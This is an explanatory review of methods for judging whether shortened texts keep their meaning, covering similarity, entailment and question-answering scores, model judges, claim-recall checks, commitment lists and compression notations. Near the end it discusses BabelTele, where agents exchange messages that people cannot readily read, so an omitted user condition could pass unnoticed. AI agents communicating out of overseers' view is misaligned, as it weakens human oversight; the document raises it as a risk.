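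As with the student essays, rewording a text can move its embedding further than changing its meaning does. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversing the meaning while keeping most of the words moved the embedding less than a faithful restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When the researchers controlled for shared words, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons, so embeddings do reflect meaning.

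Entailment scores use a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When Baral required entailment in both directions, the legal edits lowered the score by 67% as much as substituting an unrelated sentence did. However, the edits resemble the examples that such models are trained on, and Baral didn't test faithful paraphrases for comparison. The average entailment probability for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78, so a strict pass mark would reject many exact copies.

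Question-answering scores are computed by generating questions from one text, answering them from both and comparing the answers. If one text has "Alice hit Bob" and the other has "Bob hit Alice", the question "Who was hit?" exposes the reversal because the answers differ. Questions from the new text can reveal additions and alterations, but only questions from the source can reveal omissions.

Finally, a model judge is simply a language model with a prompt asking for a mark or a verdict.

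### A stress test with harmless rewordings

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested whether six widely used scores stay the same when the wording of a summary changes but its meaning doesn't. All six compare a summary directly with its source:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BARTScore | How probable a model finds the summary's words after reading the source |
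| SummaC-ZS, SummaC-Conv | Entailment between pairs of sentences, combined in two different ways |
| AlignScore | Agreement with the source, from a model trained on entailment, question answering and summarising |
| UniEval | A model's answers to questions about the summary's quality |
| MiniCheck | Whether the source supports each sentence |

The researchers used 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers drawn from computer science papers. The sources average between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, too long for most of these scores. The researchers therefore scored each summary sentence against short snippets of the source, each made up of a similar sentence and its neighbours. They kept the highest result for each summary sentence and averaged these results to score the whole summary. They gave the full document only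 to MiniCheck.

GPT-4o then rewrote every summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, introducing logically equivalent negations, making it more concise, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, had used the same approach on short documents and found that harmless changes could shift scores greatly.

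The paper labels the concise version "Summarized", but the prompt was closer to a request for a faithful shortening, because GPT-4o was "strictly prohibited from omitting any information or altering its original meaning". The table shows the average scores for the concise and negated versions.

| Score | Legal: original | Legal: concise | Legal: negated | Stories: original | Stories: concise | Stories: negated |
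|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Making the legal summaries more concise halved the average BARTScore and lowered the average AlignScore by a fifth, while UniEval and MiniCheck barely changed. On the computer science answers, no average changed by more than 0.02. These averages understate how much individual scores changed, because a rise for one text can cancel a fall for another.

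Changing the retrieval settings could affect the score more than shortening the text does. AlignScore gave the original legal summaries 0.36 using only the matched source sentence, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side and 0.64 with two on each side. A fall of 0.1 after shortening a legal text therefore doesn't show that the text has lost any meaning. A fixed pass mark wouldn't work either, since the expert-written story summaries scored only 0.18.

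Adding sentences copied from the source usually raised the scores. The SummaC-Conv score for the legal summaries rose from 0.33 to 0.42 after GPT-4o inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, presumably because the source supports any sentence taken from it. Using such a score to choose between shortened versions would favour those that copy whole sentences over those that condense them.

### Whether the rewordings kept the meaning

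The test depends on GPT-4o having followed its instruction not to omit anything, and the published examples show that it didn't always do so. In one, it cut a story summary from about 340 words to 120, leaving out that the white skull is half a mile away, that two torches light the prison and that the women sit on rotten grass mats. It also dropped the contrast between these women and the enslaved men working in the open air.

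Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary, and found contradictions in only 0.6 to 1.8% of the concise sentences. This check can't detect omissions, because a missing claim doesn't contradict anything. Mujahid and colleagues also acknowledge that no human verified the rewordings.

The scores probably fell because a concise sentence often merges facts from different parts of the source, while the retrieved snippet covers only one of them. Omissions are a less likely cause, because the scores assess only the sentences that remain. The researchers found that, for stories and judgments, scores tended to be lower for sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Merging sentences is a normal way to shorten a text faithfully, so these scores can underrate a faithful shortening. MiniCheck's score held steady at 0.84 despite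 the new wording, but it would also have stayed high if half the claims had been left out.

The negated versions are even more doubtful. The entailment check found contradictions in 54 to 68% of their sentences. The researchers expected this, since a negated sentence can look contradictory by itself even if the summary as a whole means the same. But their published example reverses the meaning of the original, which says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics. The rewrite says that they "do not learn" from them. If many of the rewrites contain such errors, UniEval and MiniCheck scores should have fallen, as they did by about half, and the score that failed is AlignScore, which rose slightly on the stories. We can't tell from one example how common the reversals were, so these results are poor evidence against any of these scores.

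### Checking in both directions

All six scores measure only whether the source supports the summary, which is half of the two-way test for a faithful shortening. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omitted fact leaves no words in the output to check.

The reverse check looks for each of the source's claims in the short text, which gives the claim recall.

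An invented notice reads, "The library will close on Monday for repairs, and borrowers may return books to the town hall." Someone shortens it to "The library will close on Monday, and borrowers must return books to the town hall."

| Claim | Where it comes from | Does the other text entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The library will close on Monday | Short text | Yes |
| Borrowers must return books to the town hall | Short text | No, the source only permits it |
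| The library will close on Monday | Source | Yes |
| The closure is for repairs | Source | No, the reason is missing |
| Borrowers may return books to the town hall | Source | Yes, since a duty implies permission |

Checking the short text's two claims against the source shows that only one is supported. This catches the error in "must" but not the missing repairs. The repairs are caught by checking whether the short text preserves the source's three claims, since it preserves only two, but this second check misses "must". Restoring both words gives a text that passes both checks.

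To run the checks on a longer text:

1. Split the source into claims before reading the short version, and keep conditions and hedges attached to the claims they limit.
2. Look for each claim in the short text alone, and mark it present or absent.
3. Split the short text into claims, and look for each one in the source.
4. Correct every claim that fails.

The percentages depend on how the text is split into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Gemma-27b extracted an average of 14 claims per article and GPT-4o extracted 22. Broader claims can make the same summary look more complete, so comparisons between shortened versions need a single fixed list of claims.

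The reverse check also isn't easy to automate with an entailment model. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one containing a given fact and the other omitting it. Given one randomly chosen summary of each kind, the best entailment method they tried identified the one with the omission 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers' own method changes the fact in question in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. A summary that contains the fact should become noticeably less probable, while one that omits it should hardly change. This raised the success rate to between 76 and 83%, depending on the model. But the probability also fell when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. After they subtracted that effect, the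 success rate dropped to between 59 and 62%. Much of the original fall in probability therefore seems to come from the change in wording.

### ConCISE and reconstruction scores

ConCISE measures how wordy an answer is by comparing its length (A) with the lengths of a paraphrased summary (a), a selection of its sentences (e) and a pruned version (p). The score appears to be the average share that remains:

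$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{a}{A} + \frac{e}{A} + \frac{p}{A}\right)$$

A 100-word answer that is shortened to 60, 50 and 40 words scores 0.5, the average share of words kept. The paper's definitions would make the score the share removed, but then wordier answers would score higher, whereas the scores rise with human ratings of conciseness (correlations of 0.47 to 0.63).

ConCISE scores matched people's judgements of which of two answers was more concise in 90 to 94% of comparisons. Ghafari and colleagues created the wordy answers by telling GPT-4o to add repetition and make each answer notably longer. A word count might have done as well on such pairs, but they didn't test one.

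ConCISE can't identify a faithful shortening, because two of the three versions it uses are summaries. A separate check tests whether each version kept the meaning, but the result doesn't enter the formula. If the model drops half the claims, the score counts them as padding.

An earlier paper, *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues, 2023), scored how well GPT-4 could restore a text after compressing it. GPT-4 compressed excerpts from ten short stories into a form that needed to be readable only by another instance of GPT-4, which then rebuilt them. The "exact" score combined the amount of compression with the number of characters that differed between the original and rebuilt texts, while the "semantic" score combined it with the similarity between the two texts' embeddings.

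GPT-4's basic compression got the highest semantic score, 1.0. The file compressor zlib restored every character but scored only about 0.6 because it saved less space. Gilbert and colleagues say that GPT-4 achieved its small sizes by discarding key information. Any formula that rewards brevity can let it offset lost claims, unless the formula weights losses as heavily as Mu and Lim's does. The embeddings could also miss small reversals of meaning. The excerpts came from well-known stories such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", so GPT-4 may have restored some passages from memory.

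### How reliable model judges are

Model judges can assess meaning, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that they are much better at finding errors in a text than at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. The study paired each correct note with a copy that had one fact removed, added or altered, then had a GPT model judge each note against the transcript.

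Across eight prompts, the judge scored the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with a removed fact (ties count as half, so chance is 50%). Explicitly asking about completeness, as half of the prompts did, helped only a little. A Gemini model showed the same gap.

Judges did better when they checked a list of facts one by one. For a held-out set of notes, a model extracted about 39 facts from each transcript without seeing the note, and the judge marked each fact present or absent. This raised the result for removed facts to 79%. A judge given a similar list but asked for one overall score reached only 63%, so most of the gain came from marking each fact separately. Kaliutau similarly found that a checklist made judges approve far fewer planted changes.

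In practice, a judge sees one text and has no correct copy to compare it with. The most sensitive method that needs no such copy used a single prompt telling the model to list the facts and check each one, and let it reason at length. This method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the correct ones. Among notes with no trace of the removed fact, it flagged 53%.

These figures probably understate what is possible for faithful shortening. Some of the "omissions" removed a fact that the note still stated elsewhere, which is what a good shortening does with repetition. Another method flagged a note only if a critical fact was absent. Including less important facts raised its detection from 25% to 59%, but it then flagged 36% of the correct notes, because medical notes often leave such facts out. A faithful shortening has to keep them, so many of those flags would be right if the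 text were meant to be one. The researchers ran no test on texts that a model had shortened. Fox also works at Composo, a company that uses model judges in its product.

The difficulty also appears outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed items and false ones. Three models were also asked to find inserted lines, and each scored at least 86. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot, which suggests that the models need something in the text to attend to. Newer models may do better. An ordinary file-comparison program can also find deleted lines, but it doesn't help once someone has reworded the text.

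Judges also make mistakes in the other direction. In *Averaging Bias*, the best judge disagreed with a human in 10 to 14% of cases about whether the source supported a sentence, and the worst disagreed in up to 29%. Even the best judge will therefore often be wrong about at least one sentence in a ten-sentence text. In *A Red Teaming Framework*, models rated their own summaries higher than other models did, so the model that shortened a text shouldn't be the only judge of the result.

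Overall scores can also be misleading. When Baral had a DeepSeek model deduct one point for each legal error, it gave clauses whose legal effect had been reversed an average of 6.69 out of 10. The model was much stricter with a simpler prompt that didn't list the types of error. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, model judges' scores for simplicity and preserved meaning were strongly correlated (0.82, compared with 0.25 for human experts). A model that scores brevity and fidelity at the same time may also fail to separate them.

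A score can also agree with human ratings without measuring meaning. Baral compared scores with law students' ratings of how well simplified insurance clauses preserved their legal meaning. The difference in length alone correlated with these ratings at 0.64, higher than any embedding or entailment score. This is probably because the students deducted points for errors, and most errors were omissions, which tend to shorten a clause. A score that relied on length would match such ratings well but penalise a faithful shortening for being short.

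## Listing a text's commitments before shortening it

Fox and colleagues found that model judges caught more omissions when they checked off a list of facts one by one. Trukhina and Vashkelis propose making a similar list before shortening a text, then writing the short version from it. Their method, Context Codec, is for chat histories and long prompts. It lists the text's commitments, which are any facts, conditions, decisions, preferences or limits whose loss could make a later answer wrong.

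### What a summary of a trip leaves out

In one example, a user plans four days in Lisbon in early October on a moderate budget. The user wants walkable neighbourhoods, local food, bookshops and viewpoints, but no heavy nightlife and no rental car. The assistant suggests a day trip to Sintra and a base in Baixa or Chiado, two central districts. The user agrees to the districts, rules out lodging far from the centre, and asks for rainy-day alternatives, transport notes and rough costs.

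The paper then gives a typical prose summary of this conversation. The summary includes the length of the trip, the month, the budget, the four things the user likes, the possible trip to Sintra, and the transport and rainy-day options. It leaves out the limits on nightlife, rental cars and lodging, the choice of districts, and the request for costs.

The summary passes the one-way entailment test because everything in it follows from the conversation. But a model planning from it could rent a car and book a hotel by the airport without contradicting it. Three of the five details the summary leaves out are things the user did not want, which are easy to drop because a description of a trip reads well without them.

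### From a conversation to a list

Context Codec has eight steps:

1. Split the history into regions, such as goals, decisions, preferences, safety limits and recent messages.
2. Extract the commitments with a language model, fixed rules or both, and attach each one to the passage it comes from.
3. Normalise them, so that "no external libraries" and "don't use libs" become the same entry.
4. Mark conflicts, and mark choices that the user has rejected or replaced.
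5. Rank the entries by relevance to the current question, recency, importance and a few other qualities.
6. Write as many as the length limit allows in a compact notation.
7. Decode the notation into a new list and compare it with the most important entries of the old one.
8. If something is missing or doubtful, add the original wording, allow more length or leave the text uncompressed.

A tight length limit means dropping the lowest-ranked claims, so the result is a summary. A faithful shortening would require treating every claim as a commitment and accepting whatever length results. Ranking by recency also makes standing instructions more likely to be dropped, because users tend to give them at the start of a task.

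An entry has nine fields. For the rule against external libraries, taken from a request for a computer program, they are:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Constraint |
| Subject | External libraries |
| Relation | Allowed |
| Value | False |
| Modality | Must |
| Scope | The program the model writes |
| Source | The user's third message |
| Confidence | 0.96 |
| Importance | 5 |

Two entries are equivalent if they have the same type, subject, relation and scope, and equal values. They conflict if the first four match but the values are incompatible. A program can therefore compare lists by matching fields, without a similarity score. But the definition leaves out modality, so "must not use libraries" and "should not use libraries" would match unless the extractor gave them different types. A reworded hedge could go undetected for the same reason. Adding modality to the comparison would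 fix this.

The confidence score determines when to keep the original wording:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.30\,s + 0.25\,g + 0.20\,r + 0.15\,f + 0.10\,k$$

Here s is support from an exact source passage, g is agreement between independent extractors, r is successful recovery after decoding, f is a valid format, and k is an obvious clue in the source, such as a number or a negation. If the score is below 0.70, the source passage is included with the entry. If it is below 0.50 and the commitment is important, the whole original message is kept. Entries for safety limits always include their source passage.

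Trukhina and Vashkelis call these weights illustrative, and the weights need tuning. If two extractors disagree completely but every other signal is perfect, the score is still 0.75, which is high enough to discard the original wording of an ordinary commitment.

### Plain and weighted recall

To measure what survives, let A be the set of commitments that the current question needs, A(z) the set that a reader can recover from the compressed text z, and w(a) the importance of commitment a:

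$$\text{plain recall} = \frac{|A \cap A(z)|}{|A|} \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A \cap A(z)} w(a)}{\sum_{a \in A} w(a)}$$

Plain recall is claim recall restricted to the commitments that matter for the question. Suppose a travel planner needs six of the Lisbon commitments, with these invented weights: the dates 5, no rental car 5, the budget 3, the districts 2, the costs 2 and bookshops 1. If the short version loses only one of the six, plain recall is 5/6 = 0.83, whichever one it loses. Weighted recall is 13/18 = 0.72 if it loses the rule about the car and 17/18 = 0.94 if it loses the bookshops.

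Neither number falls when the short version adds something. The paper's own compact version of the Lisbon conversation lists Sintra under "PLAN", although the assistant only suggested it and the user never replied to the suggestion. The prose summary's wording, "may take a Sintra day trip", is more accurate. The compact version also requires a day-by-day format, which nobody asks for in the printed conversation.

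Catching additions requires checking each statement in the shortened text against the original. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) presents a method that does this for agents. After an ordinary model summarises the agent's history, a judge looks in the history for the source of each summary entry and deletes any entry that has none, leaving the wording of the rest unchanged. The method can remove invented requirements, but it can't restore any that the summary left out.

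Trukhina and Vashkelis also propose commitment density, the number of preserved commitments per token. Like the compression rate, it can give a better score to a text that has lost commitments. In all five of their test cases, free prose had a higher density than a version that kept everything, because it was much shorter.

### Evidence from five short texts

The study behind Context Codec is very small, covering only five prompts and chat histories of 68 to 131 tokens. Trukhina and Vashkelis listed 12 to 15 commitments for each and wrote each case in five formats, including JSON, a standard format for structured data, and two versions of their own notation, CCL. The table shows the averages.

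| Format | Plain recall | Weighted recall | Tokens | Length as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 0.61 | 0.57 | 27.6 | 32% |
| CCL-Min | 0.94 | 0.93 | 51.0 | 58% |
| Structured prose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.4 | 76% |
| CCL-Core | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71.2 | 78% |
| JSON | 1.00 | 1.00 | 118.6 | 129% |

The same two people chose the commitments, wrote the compressed versions and scored them, so a recall of 1.00 means only that they could find what they had put there. They acknowledge this and describe a better test, which they haven't run, in which a model rebuilds the list of commitments from the compressed version alone. The free prose was also less than half as long as the structured prose, so its losses may be due more to its length than to its format.

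Structured prose, which is ordinary language written to include every listed commitment, did as well as CCL-Core and was slightly shorter on average, although the paper's discussion describes CCL-Core as more compact. The token counts come from splitting the text into words and punctuation marks. With an OpenAI tokeniser, one printed version of the Lisbon notation has 93 tokens instead of 67, so the notation may save even less in practice. If the method helps, it is more likely because of the list than the notation. A writer could use the list as a checklist and write the short version in plain sentences.

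The method depends most on the second step. If the extractor misses the rule about rental cars, that rule has no entry and no confidence score, so nothing triggers the fallback. The comparison in step 7 won't catch the omission either, because it uses the same list. People can reduce this risk by checking the list. In Salle and colleagues' study of Claude Code sessions, humans confirmed each constraint before a model looked for it in the summaries, and the model had to quote the words that supported its verdict. Extracting from one message at a time, as with the separate store of rules for agents, should also help.

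### Shortening by deleting words

A much simpler way to avoid invented claims is to allow no new words. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, trained a small model to do this. They had GPT-4 shorten meeting transcripts by removing unimportant words, and told it not to reorder, change, abbreviate or add any. They gave it at most 512 tokens at a time, because it cut longer passages too heavily. The small model learned from the original and shortened transcripts to estimate the probability that each word should stay. To halve a text, the program keeps the half of the words with the highest probabilities, in their original order.

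This worked well on transcripts like those in the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.9 on questions about transcripts that the program had cut to about a third of their length, compared with 87.8 using the originals.

Deleting a word can create a false claim even when no new words are added, so the design does not guarantee faithfulness, although Pan and colleagues argue that it does. In one of their examples, GPT-4 shortened text from a report asking a city council to adopt three resolutions. The short version keeps the phrase "three resolutions" but lists only two, omitting the plan to join the Victory Pace programme.

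*Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that keeps "not", "no" and "never" because losing them would change the meaning. But one of its optional steps deletes modal verbs, which would turn both "Borrowers may return books" and "Borrowers must return books" into "Borrowers return books".

Deletion doesn't always save money either. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed prepositions, conjunctions, modal verbs and other small words from test questions. The questions became about 15 tokens shorter, but GPT-5.4's answers became 18 tokens longer and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 13 longer. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so the total cost rose by 15% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy also tended to fall. Short questions have little padding, so these results may not apply to a rambling transcript.

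### One claim per line

Arbuzov and colleagues instead have the model rewrite the text in Telegraph English, a notation of capitals and symbols that they designed. Each line contains one claim. About 40 symbols stand for logical and other relations, such as an arrow for causation and "VS" for a contrast, and tags such as "LIKELY" and "POSSIBLE" mark certainty. As in Context Codec, the model works out the claims before cutting anything. The prompt tells it to identify the concepts, extract the claims and map the relations between them, and only then remove repetition. Finally, the model checks the numbers and citations.

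Arbuzov and colleagues compared Telegraph English with LLMLingua-2 on 4,081 passages of up to 1,000 words, taken from 339 long documents. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote each passage in Telegraph English, and LLMLingua-2 shortened the same passages with a target of 50%. GPT-4.1 then wrote multiple-choice questions from the original passages, each with a reworded correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. One set covered the main fact in each passage. A harder set of 801 questions covered fine details, with wrong answers that differed only slightly from the correct one, such as 4.3% instead of 4.8%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

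| Questions | Model answering | Original | Telegraph English | LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main facts | GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Main facts | GPT-4o-mini | 99.1 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Main facts | GPT-4.1-nano | 98.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Details | GPT-4o | 99.6 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Details | GPT-4o-mini | 93.8 | 84.3 | 82.0 |

Telegraph English did better in every row, but the paper's claim of matched lengths is doubtful. Telegraph English kept 58.5% of the tokens on average, while LLMLingua-2 was set to keep 50%. The real difference may be smaller, because in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* LLMLingua-2 kept 57% of the characters at the 50% setting. Still, a small difference in length could account for the gaps of 0.1 to 1.1 points on main facts. The advantage of up to 11 points on details, cited in the paper's abstract, comes from a comparison with LLMLingua-2 set to 33%,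 so Telegraph English kept far more of the text.

Arbuzov and colleagues offer four explanations for the advantage. Rewriting keeps a number with its unit and a noun with its modifier. Symbols preserve links such as "therefore", which a deletion program may remove. Repeating names avoids pronouns that no longer refer to anything. The length of the rewrite varies with how dense the passage is, while a deletion program with a fixed target cuts dense and wordy passages equally. All four are plausible, but the researchers tested none of them separately. They also suggest that symbols help small models most, because these are worse at guessing missing links. The table doesn't support this, since the larger GPT-4o gained 3.2 points on details from Telegraph English and GPT-4o-mini gained 2.3.

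Rewriting doesn't always beat deletion. On meeting transcripts, Zakazov and colleagues found that even GPT-5 did worse than the deletion program LLMLingua-2. Asked to halve the length, GPT-5 kept about 56% of the text, but another model could answer only 25% of the questions from its version, compared with 42% from LLMLingua-2's. LLMLingua-2 had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection of meetings. But the result also suggests that the instructions for rewriting matter, and Telegraph English's rule against dropping anything a reader couldn't infer may help more than its symbols do.

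Even so, the paper's opening example breaks the rule. The source sentence says that machine learning reduced false positives "by approximately 12% compared to traditional methods". In Telegraph English this becomes "FALSE-POSITIVE-12%", which omits the comparison. It also omits "approximately", although the notation has a symbol for it. The second hyphen is a minus sign but the first only joins two words, so a reader could take the line to mean that 12% of the results were false positives.

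### Text that only models can read

A person can find these faults by comparing the short version with the source. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave up this check in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They told models to write for another model, pick the densest words from any human language, and replace phrases with emoji or mathematical symbols. They call the result BabelTele. In one example, a court judgment about a flat becomes a block of English abbreviations, Chinese characters, Greek letters and arrows.

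The researchers tested readability with ten long passages and 30 multiple-choice questions. University students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy remained high. The paper's main result is 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length, where semantic fidelity is the share of question-answering accuracy that remained after compression. This score doesn't measure claim recall, because the questions cover only part of a text and a reader can guess some answers.

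Results also depended heavily on which model did the compressing. On 214 questions about long passages, six models kept between 96 and 99.5% of their usual accuracy when they read GPT-5.4's BabelTele, but only 74 to 81% when they read Kimi's. Kimi did no better than the others at reading its own version, so it had probably lost or obscured information rather than used wording that only Kimi could understand. DeepSeek also needed about five times as many reasoning tokens to answer from Kimi's text as from the originals.

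In one test, models answered questions about long conversations only slightly more accurately from BabelTele's unreadable versions than from ordinary summaries of almost the same length. Accuracy was 64.8% with the original conversations, 62.5% with the BabelTele versions and 61.1% with the summaries. On other texts, BabelTele's advantage over summaries grew as the compression became stronger.

The legal example shows why someone might want to check such a text. The English excerpt names the buyer as Wan Xiaxia, but the Chinese characters in the BabelTele version read "Wan Xiaoxia". Unless the model was working from a Chinese original, it had to guess the characters and changed the name. A reader who knows no Chinese couldn't notice this. Asking a model to translate the text back might not help, since the translation could repeat the error or fill a gap with a plausible guess.

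Zhu and colleagues also had pairs of agents exchange messages in BabelTele. This used 39 to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of the original score. If one agent left out a user's condition, a person reading the messages would probably not notice. The researchers warn in their risk statement that converting a text to BabelTele may change how it works in unexpected ways and could compromise safety in critical uses.

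Keeping the source lets someone investigate an error later, but only if they suspect one. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* considers an agent whose memory keeps only a damaged text, leaving a model to reconstruct the rest. The errors read fluently, with one name, number or negation replaced by another, and nobody has the original to compare. The paper recommends storing the user's names, quantities and commitments exactly, next to the compressed text, and labelling any reconstruction as such.
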